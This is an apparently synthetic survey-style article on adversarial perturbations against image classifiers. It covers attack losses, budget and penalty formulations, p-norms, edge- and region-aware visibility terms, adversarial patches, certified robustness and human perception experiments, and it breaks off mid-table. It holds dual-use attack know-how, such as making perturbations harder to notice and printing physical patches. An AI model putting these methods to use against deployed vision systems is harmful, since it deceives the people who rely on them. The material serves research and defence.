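# Limits on the visibility of adversarial perturbations: p-norms and terms based on edges and regions

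## How an adversarial perturbation is found and where visibility enters

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, computed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most research concerns image classifiers, which give a picture a label such as "dog" or "school bus". Interest grew after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to a photograph could alter a neural network's prediction. In one set of the paper's pictures, the classifier AlexNet labels every altered photograph an ostrich. The paper magnifies the alterations tenfold to display them.

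An attacker can run the classifier to check whether its output is wrong. It is harder to check whether people would notice the change, because the computation may go through thousands of candidate images, too many to show to a viewer. The designer of the attack therefore uses a formula to estimate how visible the change is. The simplest formulas are p-norms, which measure only the size of the pixel changes, without using the picture itself. Others take the picture's edges, textures and regions into account. Both kinds are used at the same point in the computation.

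### Image, classifier, loss and gradient

A program represents an image as a list of numbers, x, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A greyscale image has one number per pixel and a colour image has three (red, green and blue). The classifier gives each possible label a probability and returns the label with the highest probability. The perturbation r is a list of the same length as x, and the altered image is x + r.

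A loss is a number that measures how far the classifier's output is from a goal. In training, the goal is the correct label, and the training program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to reduce an attack loss J. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a specific wrong label, and J can be minus the logarithm of that label's probability, which is about 2.3 when the probability is 10% and about 0.1 when it is 90%. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label is acceptable, and J can be the ordinary training loss for the true label with its sign reversed.

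The choice of J matters. Carlini and Wagner (2016) compared seven versions in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and found that the best and worst differed in quality by a factor of three. Their preferred version uses the gap between the target label's raw score and the highest raw score among the other labels.

The loss gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel value changes. If the gradient at one pixel is −2, raising that pixel by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.02. One backward pass through the network yields the gradient for all the pixels at once, so the search takes little compute. The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient only to determine whether to raise or lower each pixel, then shifts all of them by the same small amount in a single step. Slower methods take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

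All this assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model's structure and weights. Without it (the black-box case), the attacker has to estimate the gradient from queries, or compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target model.

### A budget or a price

Nothing in J keeps the picture intact. For that the designer adds a second number, d(x, x + r), which is meant to grow as the change becomes easier to see. There are two common ways to use it. The budget form is:

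minimise J(x + r), subject to d(x, x + r) ≤ ε and every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here d acts as a constraint and ε is the budget. A change that uses 99% of the budget costs no more than one that uses 10%, so the search has no reason to stop short of the limit. The penalty form removes the limit and charges for visibility instead:

minimise J(x + r) + λ · d(x, x + r), subject to every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

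The weight λ is an exchange rate. It fixes how much attack loss the search will accept in return for one unit less of d. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that only three perturbations were available in a targeted attack:

| Perturbation | Attack loss J | Target label's probability | Visibility d | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 82% | 5.0 | 0.70 | 2.70 | 10.20 |
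| B | 0.9 | 41% | 2.0 | 1.10 | 1.90 | 4.90 |
| C | 2.5 | 8% | 0.5 | 2.55 | 2.75 | 3.50 |

At λ = 0.1 the search returns perturbation A, which is strong and conspicuous. At λ = 0.5 it returns B, and at λ = 2 it returns C, which is faint and probably fails. The designer therefore wants the largest λ at which the attack still works.

The two forms are not quite interchangeable, because some values of ε have no matching λ. If a perturbation D with an attack loss of 1.8 and a visibility of 1.6 is added to the example, the search under a budget of 1.7 returns D, since A and B exceed the limit and C has a higher loss. But no value of λ returns D, because A or B has a lower total when λ is below about 1.07, and C does when λ is above it. Szegedy and colleagues noted when they first used a penalty that it would give the exact answer if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips). A neural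 network's loss generally is not convex, so they got an approximation.

Their starting problem, closely related to the budget form, was to find the smallest change that produces the chosen label. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) note in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* that solving it is equivalent to solving the budget problem for every ε, which makes it more general and also harder.

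In practice, the weight on a penalty is hard to choose. Carlini and Wagner put their constant, c, on the attack term, so it works as 1/λ. On images of handwritten digits, their attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but it changed the images more than necessary because the first steps moved towards the target label without keeping the distance small. They chose the smallest c that worked, using a 20-round search to find it. According to Rony and colleagues, the best weight varies by orders of magnitude across images and models. Their method adjusts the weight during the attack, raising it while the classifier still gives the right answer and lowering it once the classifier errs.

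Attacks use penalties mostly because they work with almost any d. A budget requires a way to move each step back inside the limit, which is easy for the common p-norms but awkward for a distance that imitates human vision. An attack in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) combines the two by penalizing only the part of the change that exceeds its budget. If the result still breaks the limit, the attack multiplies λ by ten and starts again. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) includes a version with no λ, in which an evolutionary algorithm maintains a population of perturbations and searches for the best balance between attack strength and visibility.

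Whichever form the designer picks, the search lowers d, which is a formula and not a measurement of what people notice. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports lower values on learned perceptual distances but notes that these do not directly establish that people notice the perturbations less.

The remaining condition, that pixels stay between 0 and 1, is the simplest case of a feasible set, which is the set of perturbations that can exist at all. This condition still allows values that an ordinary image file can't store, because the file has only 256 brightness levels per channel. Carlini and Wagner found perturbations so small that rounding to those levels could stop them from working.

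### Added perturbations and opaque patches

So far r has been added to the picture, changing each pixel's value slightly. An opaque patch instead replaces part of the picture. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) gave up on imperceptible changes and trained a small image to change the classifier's output wherever it is placed. In their demonstration, the classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the patch printed as a sticker and placed next to the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

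When a patch is laid over a scene, the size of the change, which affects visibility, depends on the scene pixels underneath. A patch pixel of 0.50 changes the image by 0.05 over a scene pixel of 0.45 and by 0.40 over a scene pixel of 0.90. *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Czaja, Fendley and colleagues, 2018), a study of satellite images, gives this overlay its own symbol in the formula to distinguish it from addition, and assumes that each pixel belongs wholly to the patch or wholly to the scene.

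A perturbation that works on one exact image may fail once a camera sees it from another angle or in other light. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with a method called expectation over transformation. At each step, the program draws random viewing conditions (rotation, scale, brightness, camera noise), applies them to the image, and lowers the average attack loss over the draws. The visibility penalty is also an average, taken over the distance between the altered and original images after the same transformation is applied to both. In a test of 1,000 altered images under 1,000 random transformations each, the classifier returned the chosen wrong label in 96.4% of the views on average. An example that must work under rotation, shifting and rescaling needs a larger perturbation than one that must work only under rotation up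 to 30 degrees. The method gives no guarantee for conditions outside the chosen range.

### Two meanings of "subtle"

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) separates two senses in which papers call a perturbation subtle. A perturbation is indistinguishable if a person cannot detect it even when comparing the altered image with the original. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) says that in early results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the human eye could not tell the altered pictures from the originals. An input is non-suspicious if it looks like a real input by itself. For example, a photograph of a red car repainted blue is non-suspicious, even though anyone who compares it with a photograph of the car before repainting sees the change at once.

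Gilmer and colleagues point out that whether an observer detects a change depends not only on the image but also on how long they have to decide and whether they are motivated to look for one. They also searched for a real system in which an attacker would strictly need the altered image to be indistinguishable from the original, and as of 2018 had found no compelling example. An attacker might well benefit from a fainter change, but could usually still succeed with a visible one. Brown and colleagues suggest that people who notice an adversarial patch may take it for art.

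Any distance d between x and x + r is measured from an original, so it can help show whether the two pictures are indistinguishable but is little help in judging whether the altered picture looks odd alone. In the patch experiments, for example, Brown and colleagues disguised a patch by keeping it close to a tie-dye pattern and giving it the outline of a peace sign. They measured the patch's distance from the disguise, without regard to the scene it would cover, and the disguised patch retained much of its effectiveness.

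### Edges, regions and "edge alignment"

Terms based on the content of the picture need some description of that content. An edge map marks where brightness or colour changes sharply. A segmentation divides the picture into regions, such as a roof, a lawn or a shadow, and assigns every pixel to one of them. Here is one invented row of eight pixels, dark on the left and bright on the right, with two possible perturbations below it:

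| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Right neighbour minus left | – | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.01 | −0.01 | – |
| Edge map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Region | roof | roof | roof | roof | lawn | lawn | lawn | lawn |
| Change at the edge | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.06 | −0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
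| Change by region | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

The edge map marks pixels whose values differ from a neighbour's by a large amount (here, more than 0.1). The Sobel detector does roughly this in two dimensions. The Canny detector also smooths the picture first and thins the result into lines. An edge map can be binary, with only 0 and 1, or record edge strength on a scale from 0 to 1.

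Edges often coincide with the boundaries of regions, as they do in this row, but not always. A striped awning is one region with many edges inside it. The boundary between a grey roof and a grey road may have no edge that a detector can find.

People describe both perturbations in the table as aligned with edges, but they are nearly opposites. "Change at the edge" alters only the pixels where the picture is already busy, because a change is harder to see among other changes, an effect called visual masking. Bassett, Graves and Reilly (2020), in *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations*, do this with a per-pixel budget that shrinks towards zero as the edge map does. Yet the "change at the edge" pattern itself jumps between pixels 3 and 4, in the middle of the roof, and again between pixels 5 and 6, in the middle of the lawn.

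"Change by region" alters every pixel, including those in smooth areas, and its only abrupt change is at the edge of the roof. It relies more on plausibility than on masking, since a slightly lighter roof still looks like a plausible roof. Czaja and colleagues have this kind of change in mind when they ask that a patch respect the outline of a building or the border of a shadow. They suggest segmenting the scene as one way to do this, and in their own work they use a Canny edge term as a loose approximation.

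Rules written for "change at the edge" and "change by region" can conflict. A budget of 0.01 for smooth pixels rules out "change by region", and requiring the change to be constant within each region rules out "change at the edge". A uniform darkening could pass both tests on a leafy hedge, where nearly every pixel has texture, but on a bare wall the designer has to choose between the two rules.

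## What a p-norm limit controls

A p-norm needs no map of edges or regions, only the list of pixel changes, r. For p of 1 or more, the definition in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) is:

‖r‖ₚ = (|r₁|ᵖ + |r₂|ᵖ + … + |rₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum and the result approaches the size of that change, which is the infinity-norm. The 0-norm has its own definition, the number of changes that are not zero. Here are the four common cases for a perturbation of four values:

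| Norm | How to compute it | Result for (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0-norm | Count the non-zero changes | 2 |
| 1-norm | Add up the sizes of the changes | 0.07 |
| 2-norm | Add up the squares and take the square root | 0.05 |
| Infinity-norm | Take the size of the largest change | 0.04 |

The 0-norm isn't strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves its value the same. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) points out that a 0-norm limit restricts how many pixels change but not by how much, while an infinity-norm limit restricts the change at each pixel but lets the attacker alter all of them. Papers also differ in what the 0-norm counts. The 2019 definition counts each colour value separately, so one altered colour pixel can add 3, whereas *Feature Squeezing* counts whole pixels.

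### The best perturbation under each limit

The choice of p affects the shape of the perturbation as well as its size. To see why, replace the attack loss J by a straight-line approximation. If g is the loss gradient, then for a small perturbation:

J(x + r) ≈ J(x) + g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + gₙrₙ

The attacker wants to lower J, so each change should have the opposite sign to its gradient entry. The predicted drop in J is then |g₁||r₁| + |g₂||r₂| + … + |gₙ||rₙ|, and the attacker only has to choose the size of each change.

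An infinity-norm limit of ε lets the attacker change each value by up to ε, regardless of how much the other values change. The attacker therefore changes every value by the full ε, even those with small gradient entries.

A 1-norm limit caps the sum of the absolute changes to all the values. Changing a value by 0.01 in the right direction lowers the loss by 0.01 times the size of that value's gradient entry, so the attacker should put the whole change into the value with the largest entry. If several entries tie for largest, the attacker can divide the change among them in any way.

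A 2-norm limit is also shared among the values, but large changes use up disproportionately more of it because the formula squares them. Raising a change from 0.01 to 0.02 uses three times as much of the squared limit as raising it from 0 to 0.01. The most effective approach is to start with the value that has the largest gradient entry and then spread the changes to other values, until using slightly more of the squared limit on any value would lower the loss by the same amount. This happens when the changes are proportional to the gradient.

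Suppose the gradient is (−8, 4, −4, 2) and the limit is 0.1 in each norm:

| Limit of 0.1 on the | Best changes | Predicted drop in J | 1-norm | 2-norm | Infinity-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | +0.100, 0, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.5-norm | +0.085, −0.021, +0.021, −0.005 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2-norm | +0.080, −0.040, +0.040, −0.020 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Infinity-norm | +0.100, −0.100, +0.100, −0.100 | 1.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

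*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) uses Hölder's inequality to prove the general rule behind the 1.5-norm row. For p above 1, the size of each change is proportional to |gᵢ| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). This exponent is 1 when p is 2 and falls towards 0 as p grows, so the changes approach equal size. At p = 1.5 the exponent is 2, so a gradient entry twice as large gets four times the change. At p = 1.1 it is 10, and the same entry gets 1,024 times the change.

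In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) listed the solutions for the 1-, 2- and infinity-norms and noted that the infinity-norm solution is the fast gradient sign method.

A limit of 0.1 allows far more total change in the infinity norm, so the drops in the table don't show that an infinity-norm attack is stronger. If all the perturbations are scaled to a 2-norm of 0.1, the proportional pattern lowers J by 1.0, the equal-sized pattern by 0.9, and the single change by 0.8. Huang and colleagues similarly found that, on handwritten digits, perturbations proportional to the gradient reduced a network's accuracy significantly more than perturbations of the same 2-norm built from the gradient's signs.

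The same arithmetic estimates the smallest change that succeeds. If the label in the example changes once J has fallen by 0.9, the attacker needs a change of size 0.9/18 = 0.05 in the infinity-norm, 0.9/10 = 0.09 in the 2-norm, or 0.9/8 = 0.11 in the 1-norm. The divisors are the gradient's 1-norm, 2-norm and infinity-norm, respectively. Huang and colleagues do this calculation for every wrong label and choose the one that needs the smallest change.

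All of this depends on the straight-line approximation. According to *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018), the error in the one-step solutions for the 2- and infinity-norms is of order ε², so halving a small budget cuts the error to roughly a quarter. This is why stronger attacks take many small steps. The range of pixel values is also a constraint. No value can change by more than 1, so an attack that uses all of a 1-norm budget of 20 must alter at least 20 values, even if one gradient entry is much larger than the rest.

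### From four values to a photograph

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing each one by 8/255, or eight brightness levels, gives an infinity-norm of only 0.031, but a 1-norm of about 4,722 and a 2-norm of about 12.2, which is 8/255 times the square root of 150,528.

A small white square can have almost the same 2-norm as a faint pattern over the whole picture. Turning a black square of 7 by 7 pixels white changes 147 values by 1 each, for a 2-norm of 12.1. A 2-norm limit of 12.2 therefore allows both, while an infinity-norm limit of 8/255 allows only the faint pattern.

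The number of values also explains why faint patterns can work. If the gradient entries had an average size of 0.001, changing every value by 8/255 in the right direction would lower J by about 4.7 in the straight-line approximation. For comparison, a target label with a probability of 1% has an attack loss of 4.6. The approximation is unreliable over that distance, but it shows that many tiny effects can add up.

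### Shuffling the pixels changes nothing

Each p-norm is based on a sum, a count or a maximum, none of which depends on the order of the values. An attacker could therefore shuffle a perturbation's changes among the pixels without altering any of its p-norms.

Suppose a photograph shows a clear sky above a field of grass, and someone brightens a 20-by-20-pixel square of the sky by 0.05 in all three color channels. That changes 1,200 values, with a 1-norm of 60, a 2-norm of 1.73 and an infinity-norm of 0.05. Moving the square to the grass leaves all four numbers the same, and so does scattering its 400 pixels across the picture. Scattering them may well ruin the attack, because the changes no longer match the classifier's gradient. But under a p-norm limit, only that gradient determines whether the attack puts a given set of changes in the sky or the grass.

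Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, demonstrated this weakness with photographs. Mean squared error is the squared 2-norm divided by the number of values, and their objections apply to every p-norm. They added uniform random noise to a photograph of a face. The noise looked severe on the skin and other smooth areas but was barely noticeable in patterned and textured areas. They also added the same error image to two photographs. The error closely followed the structure of one photograph, where it was much less visible than in the other.

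The signs of the changes also don't affect a p-norm. Wang and Bovik brightened every pixel of a photograph by a constant, then made a second version by randomly adding or subtracting that constant at each pixel. Both versions had a mean squared error of 400, or 20 brightness levels per pixel, but the first looked slightly brighter and the second was covered in noise. A norm can also be large when little seems to have changed. Shifting a photograph slightly to the side gave almost every pixel its neighbour's value, which produced a mean squared error of about 870 but a negligible loss of perceived quality.

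These demonstrations use chosen pictures, so measuring how often p-norms are a poor guide to visibility requires tests with human viewers. The shuffling argument needs no experiment because it follows from the formula.

### Why attackers and defenders still use norms

Norms take little computation and have no settings to tune. The squared 2-norm needs one multiplication and two additions per value, as Wang and Bovik note, and its gradient is just as simple.

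Projection, the step that moves a perturbation back inside its limit, takes little work either. Take the proportional perturbation from the table, (0.08, −0.04, 0.04, −0.02):

- For an infinity-norm limit of 0.05, cut back any change that exceeds it. The result is (0.05, −0.04, 0.04, −0.02).
- For a 2-norm limit of 0.05, multiply everything by the same factor, here one half. The result is (0.04, −0.02, 0.02, −0.01).
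- For a 1-norm limit of 0.10, take the same amount off the size of every change and stop at zero. Taking off 0.02 gives (0.06, −0.02, 0.02, 0).

The 1-norm case requires searching for the right amount to subtract. The total shrinks steadily as that amount grows, so repeatedly halving the search range finds it quickly. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* uses 32 halvings and enforces a limit on each value and the valid pixel range in the same operation.

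A norm limit also gives researchers a common standard. Two laboratories that test different attacks on the same images with an infinity-norm limit of 8/255 allow the same perturbations. If the limits depended on an edge detector, the laboratories would first have to agree on the detector and its settings.

Norms also make it possible to prove that a classifier resists every perturbation up to a given size. One widely used method, randomized smoothing, adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability p_A above one half, no perturbation with a 2-norm below the following radius can change the answer:

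R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that the method works with any classifier because the proof does not depend on the classifier's internal structure.

*RRISE* (2026) estimates that ImageNet requires up to 100,000 noisy copies per image, or more than 1,500 hours of GPU time for 50,000 images. Because p_A is an estimate, the calculation uses a cautious lower bound, and the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

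Guarantees also exist for other norms. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares methods for the 1-norm on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. One earlier method, which uses uniform noise, gives a correct and guaranteed answer for 69.8% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 29.2% at a radius of 3.

Another approach is to build a network whose outputs can change only at a limited rate as the image changes. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales such networks to billions of weights. On ImageNet, it reports gains over earlier work of 8% at a 2-norm radius of 1 and 3% at a radius of 36/255.

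These radii are small. A perturbation with a 2-norm of 1, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each value by less than one brightness level. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a 2-norm twelve times as large. Models can resist known attacks with larger perturbations, but without proof of robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey, reports that the best result of this kind on CIFAR-10 is 74% of images.

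A larger guaranteed radius isn't always better either. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows two altered versions of a photograph labelled "tennis ball". The first change is nearly imperceptible and has a 2-norm of 24.3. The second has a smaller 2-norm, 23.2, but removes the ball and leaves a strawberry as the subject. A classifier that kept the same label for every change up to 24.3 would still label the second image "tennis ball".

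### Values of p between 1 and 2

Most attacks use a p of 1, 2 or infinity, usually with no reason given. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested values from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. They wanted perturbations that were both sparse, with most of the change in a few pixels, and smooth, with little difference between neighbouring pixels. Earlier work associates both properties with changes that are hard to see.

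They attacked nine image classifiers on four datasets. Because a budget of 1 allows different perturbations in each norm, they chose the budget for each model, dataset and p that reduced accuracy to a third of its original level. They then scored the perturbations with two measures of sparsity, one of them the Gini index, and three of smoothness.

Sparsity peaked at a p of about 1.3 and fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about 1.4. To combine the measures, Duhme and colleagues rescaled each to run from 0 to 1 and looked for the p that made the lowest score as high as possible. The best values of p were mostly between 1.3 and 1.5. They clustered around 1.3 for convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of pixels, and varied more for transformers, where they were often 1.4 to 1.5.

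The peak at p = 1.3 is surprising because the straight-line calculation puts the sparsest perturbation at p = 1. Part of the explanation is that Duhme and colleagues had to use one algorithm at p = 1 and another for all higher values. Their text is inconsistent about which algorithm gives sparser perturbations near p = 1, but their counts show that the p = 1 algorithm altered more pixels for most models. The search method, as well as the norm, therefore affected the shape of the perturbations.

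Some of the measured gain in smoothness may come from smaller perturbations, because halving a perturbation makes it score as smoother under the formulas as written, even though its shape is the same. In the four-value example, lowering J by 1.0 takes a perturbation with a 2-norm of 0.125 under a 1-norm limit but only 0.100 under a 2-norm limit. The study had no human viewers, so 1.3 to 1.5 is the best range for these five measures but not necessarily for the eye.

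Duhme and colleagues also attacked adversarially trained models, which learn from attacked images as well as ordinary ones. With p near 1, attacks on these models had to alter almost the whole image, which suggests that the training was especially effective against sparse perturbations.

### How concentrated a 1-norm attack has to be

Another way to spread out a 1-norm perturbation is to keep the budget and cap each of its values. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* tests this with three existing attacks on six ordinary models, two for each of three datasets, for 18 settings in total. The 1-norm budget was 4 for small pictures and 20 for ImageNet. The experimenters lowered the cap in stages from 1 (no restriction) to 2/255 and recorded the tightest cap at which an attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate.

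The selected cap was 32/255 or lower in all 18 settings. With it, the median attack kept 97% of its success, while its largest change fell by 80%. The effective number of altered values, defined as the 1-norm squared divided by the 2-norm squared, rose by a median of 177%. This number is 1 if a single value changes and 100 if a hundred values change equally.

In one ImageNet setting, an attack called APGD-L1 succeeded on 89% of images with no cap on the change to any single value, and on 85% with a cap of 4/255. To check that the capped perturbations weren't simply smaller, the experimenters took each image on which the capped attack had succeeded and reran the uncapped attack with the same 1-norm. Nearly all the reruns succeeded. Their median largest change was 0.457, compared with 0.016 for the capped perturbations, and their effective number of altered values was 215, compared with 1,770.

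The concentrated shape given by the linear approximation is the best choice for one small step, but over many steps an attack can find other perturbations that work nearly as well against these models.

The search for a perturbation has to account for the cap from the start. When experimenters clipped an attack's finished perturbations to a cap of 16/255, its success rate fell to 3.8%. When they enforced the same cap at every step of the search, the success rate was about 92%, because the attack could make up for the lost change by altering other values.

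The percentages of success kept under a cap are measured against imperfect uncapped attacks. On one ImageNet model, APGD-L1 succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. A perfect search could never do better with the cap, since every capped perturbation is also allowed without it. The uncapped search therefore missed successful perturbations, which makes the capped results look better by comparison.

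Results were less consistent on models with adversarial training. On the two trained against infinity-norm attacks, APGD-L1 fell below 95% of its uncapped success at every cap tested, even the loosest, 64/255. This fits their training, which taught them to resist small changes spread over the whole image, so an attack with a 1-norm budget would work better with a few large changes.

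## How well norms and other distances predict what people notice

A designer sets a norm limit hoping that people won't notice any perturbation within it. Vision scientists have established methods for measuring how large a change must be before people see it, and since 2018 several groups have tested on human viewers whether norms and other distances predict which perturbations people notice.

### Just-noticeable differences and visual masking

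A just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that a person detects in a set share of attempts. Under Weber's law, it is a roughly constant fraction of the starting level. If a viewer can just tell a lamp of 100 units from one of 102, a lamp of 200 units would have to rise to about 204 for the viewer to notice the change.

The measured value depends on the test. In a two-interval forced-choice test, the viewer sees two displays in succession and chooses the one that contained a pattern. Guessing gives 50% correct answers, so experimenters often set the threshold at 75%. *Information and Perception of Meaningful Patterns* used this threshold and showed each pattern for a fifth of a second.

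In a yes/no test, the viewer sees a single display and says whether the pattern is there. Cautious viewers say "yes" less often even if their eyesight is just as good, so experimenters count both hits ("yes" when the pattern is there) and false alarms ("yes" when it isn't). They measure sensitivity by d′ (d-prime), the distance between the two rates on a normal curve, in standard deviations. Someone with 69% hits and 31% false alarms is as sensitive as someone with 50% hits and 16% false alarms, because d′ is about 1 in both cases.

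Zhang, Seemiller and Geisler (2023), in *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images*, used a yes/no test to study visual masking. Three observers saw a patch of a photograph for a quarter of a second and reported whether it contained a small striped pattern. The threshold was the strength of the stripes at which d′ reached 1. Earlier experiments from the same laboratory had found a simple rule for it:

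threshold ∝ L × C × S

L is the brightness of the background patch and C is its contrast. S measures how closely the spacing and direction of the patch's detail match those of the stripes. If C doubles while L and S stay the same, the stripes have to be twice as strong before people see them.

The 2023 experiment also showed that the sign of a change matters. Observers detected weaker stripes when the light and dark bands lined up with light and dark areas already in the patch than when light bands fell on dark areas and dark bands on light ones. A p-norm includes none of these quantities. But the experiments used one known pattern in one known place, whereas an adversarial perturbation can cover a whole picture that people may study for as long as they like.

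Engineers who hide changes in pictures, such as watermarks, use masking to map how far each pixel can change unnoticed. The map in *Active Image Indexing* (2022) allows larger changes where brightness varies steeply around a pixel (contrast masking) and adjusts the limit to the average brightness nearby (luminance adaptation). That paper describes the eye as less sensitive against dark backgrounds, while *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024) describes it as less sensitive in bright regions. Both can be true if sensitivity is greatest at medium brightness. The 2022 map also allows blue values to change about five times as much as green ones, because blue contributes much less to perceived brightness.

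Other maps calculate masking by edges separately from masking by texture, according to *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Face Recognition System* (2022). *ColorVideoVDP* (2024) also uses masking to predict visible differences between images or videos, on a scale where 1 is the detection threshold.

### An experiment on every p-norm

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Ayon Sen, Xiaojin Zhu, Liam Marshall and Robert Nowak reported an experiment that could rule out all p-norms together. They had surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which used p-norms in attacks. Half of the 27 used them because other papers did, and a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception.

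Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and used the arrow keys to strengthen or weaken a perturbation one step at a time. They could step all the way back to the original, and they submitted the picture when it became just noticeably different from it.

Each photograph had ten perturbation patterns. Two came from attacking the classifier Inception V3 with the fast gradient sign method and with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps. For the other eight, the experimenters chose a set of colour values and moved each towards mid-grey by the same number of brightness levels, a. The sets ranged from one value to all 268,203 in the picture. Some were scattered, and others formed a rectangle or covered the animal's eyes.

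The experimenters recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. They included four trials in which the picture suddenly became very noisy, to catch anyone who was clicking without looking. They kept the data from the 42 people who responded at about the right moment in all four.

If people judged by some p-norm, with one threshold per photograph, every just-noticeable version of the panda would have the same norm. The medians were far apart, as these examples show (in brightness levels on the 0–255 scale):

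| Norm | Photograph | Pattern and its median norm when just noticeable | Comparison pattern and its median norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | Panda | Fast gradient sign method: 1,068,581 | 96 scattered pixels: 8,928 |
| 2-norm | Macaw | Projected gradient descent: 1,049 | Whole picture towards mid-grey: 4,402 |
| Infinity-norm | Cat | Rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels: 35 | Square of 101 by 101 pixels: 12 |

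These comparisons rule out only the norms tested. To cover every other p, Sen and colleagues compared patterns that changed the same number of values. When s values each change by a levels, the p-norm is a · s^(1/p), so two patterns with the same s should become noticeable at the same a, whatever p is. On the cat, 288 scattered red values became noticeable at a median of 62 levels, but 288 red values around the eyes became noticeable at 37. On the panda, 288 scattered red values took 57.5 levels to become noticeable, but the red, green and blue values of 96 scattered pixels, also 288 values in total, took only 31.

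Every p-norm also predicts that changing more values by the same amount makes a pattern visible sooner. This was mostly true, with one clear exception. On the panda, a change to a central square of 101 by 101 pixels became noticeable at 6 levels, while a change to the entire picture became noticeable at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the black-and-white animal made the square's outline more prominent.

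Three other distances also failed, including earth mover's distance and structural similarity (SSIM). Earth mover's distance is the least total movement needed to turn one picture's histogram of values into the other's. When people first noticed the patterns on the cat, this distance was much larger for the whole-picture pattern than for the small rectangle. SSIM compares small windows of the two pictures, and it gave different values for the whole-picture and gradient-sign patterns on the panda.

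The deep embedding was the list of 2,048 numbers that Inception V3 computes just before its final output. On the macaw, the median distance between these lists was 1.8 for scattered red values and 13.6 for projected gradient descent. Part of that gap is probably due to the choice of network, since the attack was computed to change Inception V3's output.

The 3-norm came closest to the human data, though its values still varied widely. To compare distances with different units, the experimenters divided each by the photograph's distance from a black picture and looked for the smallest spread. This method favours distances that place just-noticeable pictures close to zero, so a different distance could come out best under another scaling.

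The evidence against p-norms is stronger. The same 42 people judged all the patterns, so differences in how cautious people were cannot explain the gaps between patterns. But the experiment covered only three photographs. Participants could also check the original at any time, so the experiment measured when people can tell a changed picture from the original, which may happen well before the picture looks suspicious by itself.

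### Small norms and similar pictures

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look similar. By this they mean that pictures can look similar even when the norm of their difference is large, and can look different even when it is small.

Their evidence that a small norm isn't necessary for two pictures to look alike resembles Wang and Bovik's shifted photograph. Slightly shifting or rotating two 32-by-32-pixel pictures left them looking much the same, but changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each, and at least one value by 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker limited to perturbations with small norms would never find such pictures.

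To test sufficiency, they asked 399 people to name what was in small pictures, choosing from ten labels. Separate groups saw unaltered pictures, adversarial versions, and versions within a similar distance that were designed to mislead people as well as the classifier. For the handwritten digits, a member of the team made these by hand in a photo editor. For the CIFAR-10 pictures, an algorithm steered the attack towards low SSIM. The percentages are the share of correct answers:

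| Size of the change | Pictures | Unaltered | Adversarial | Also designed to mislead people |
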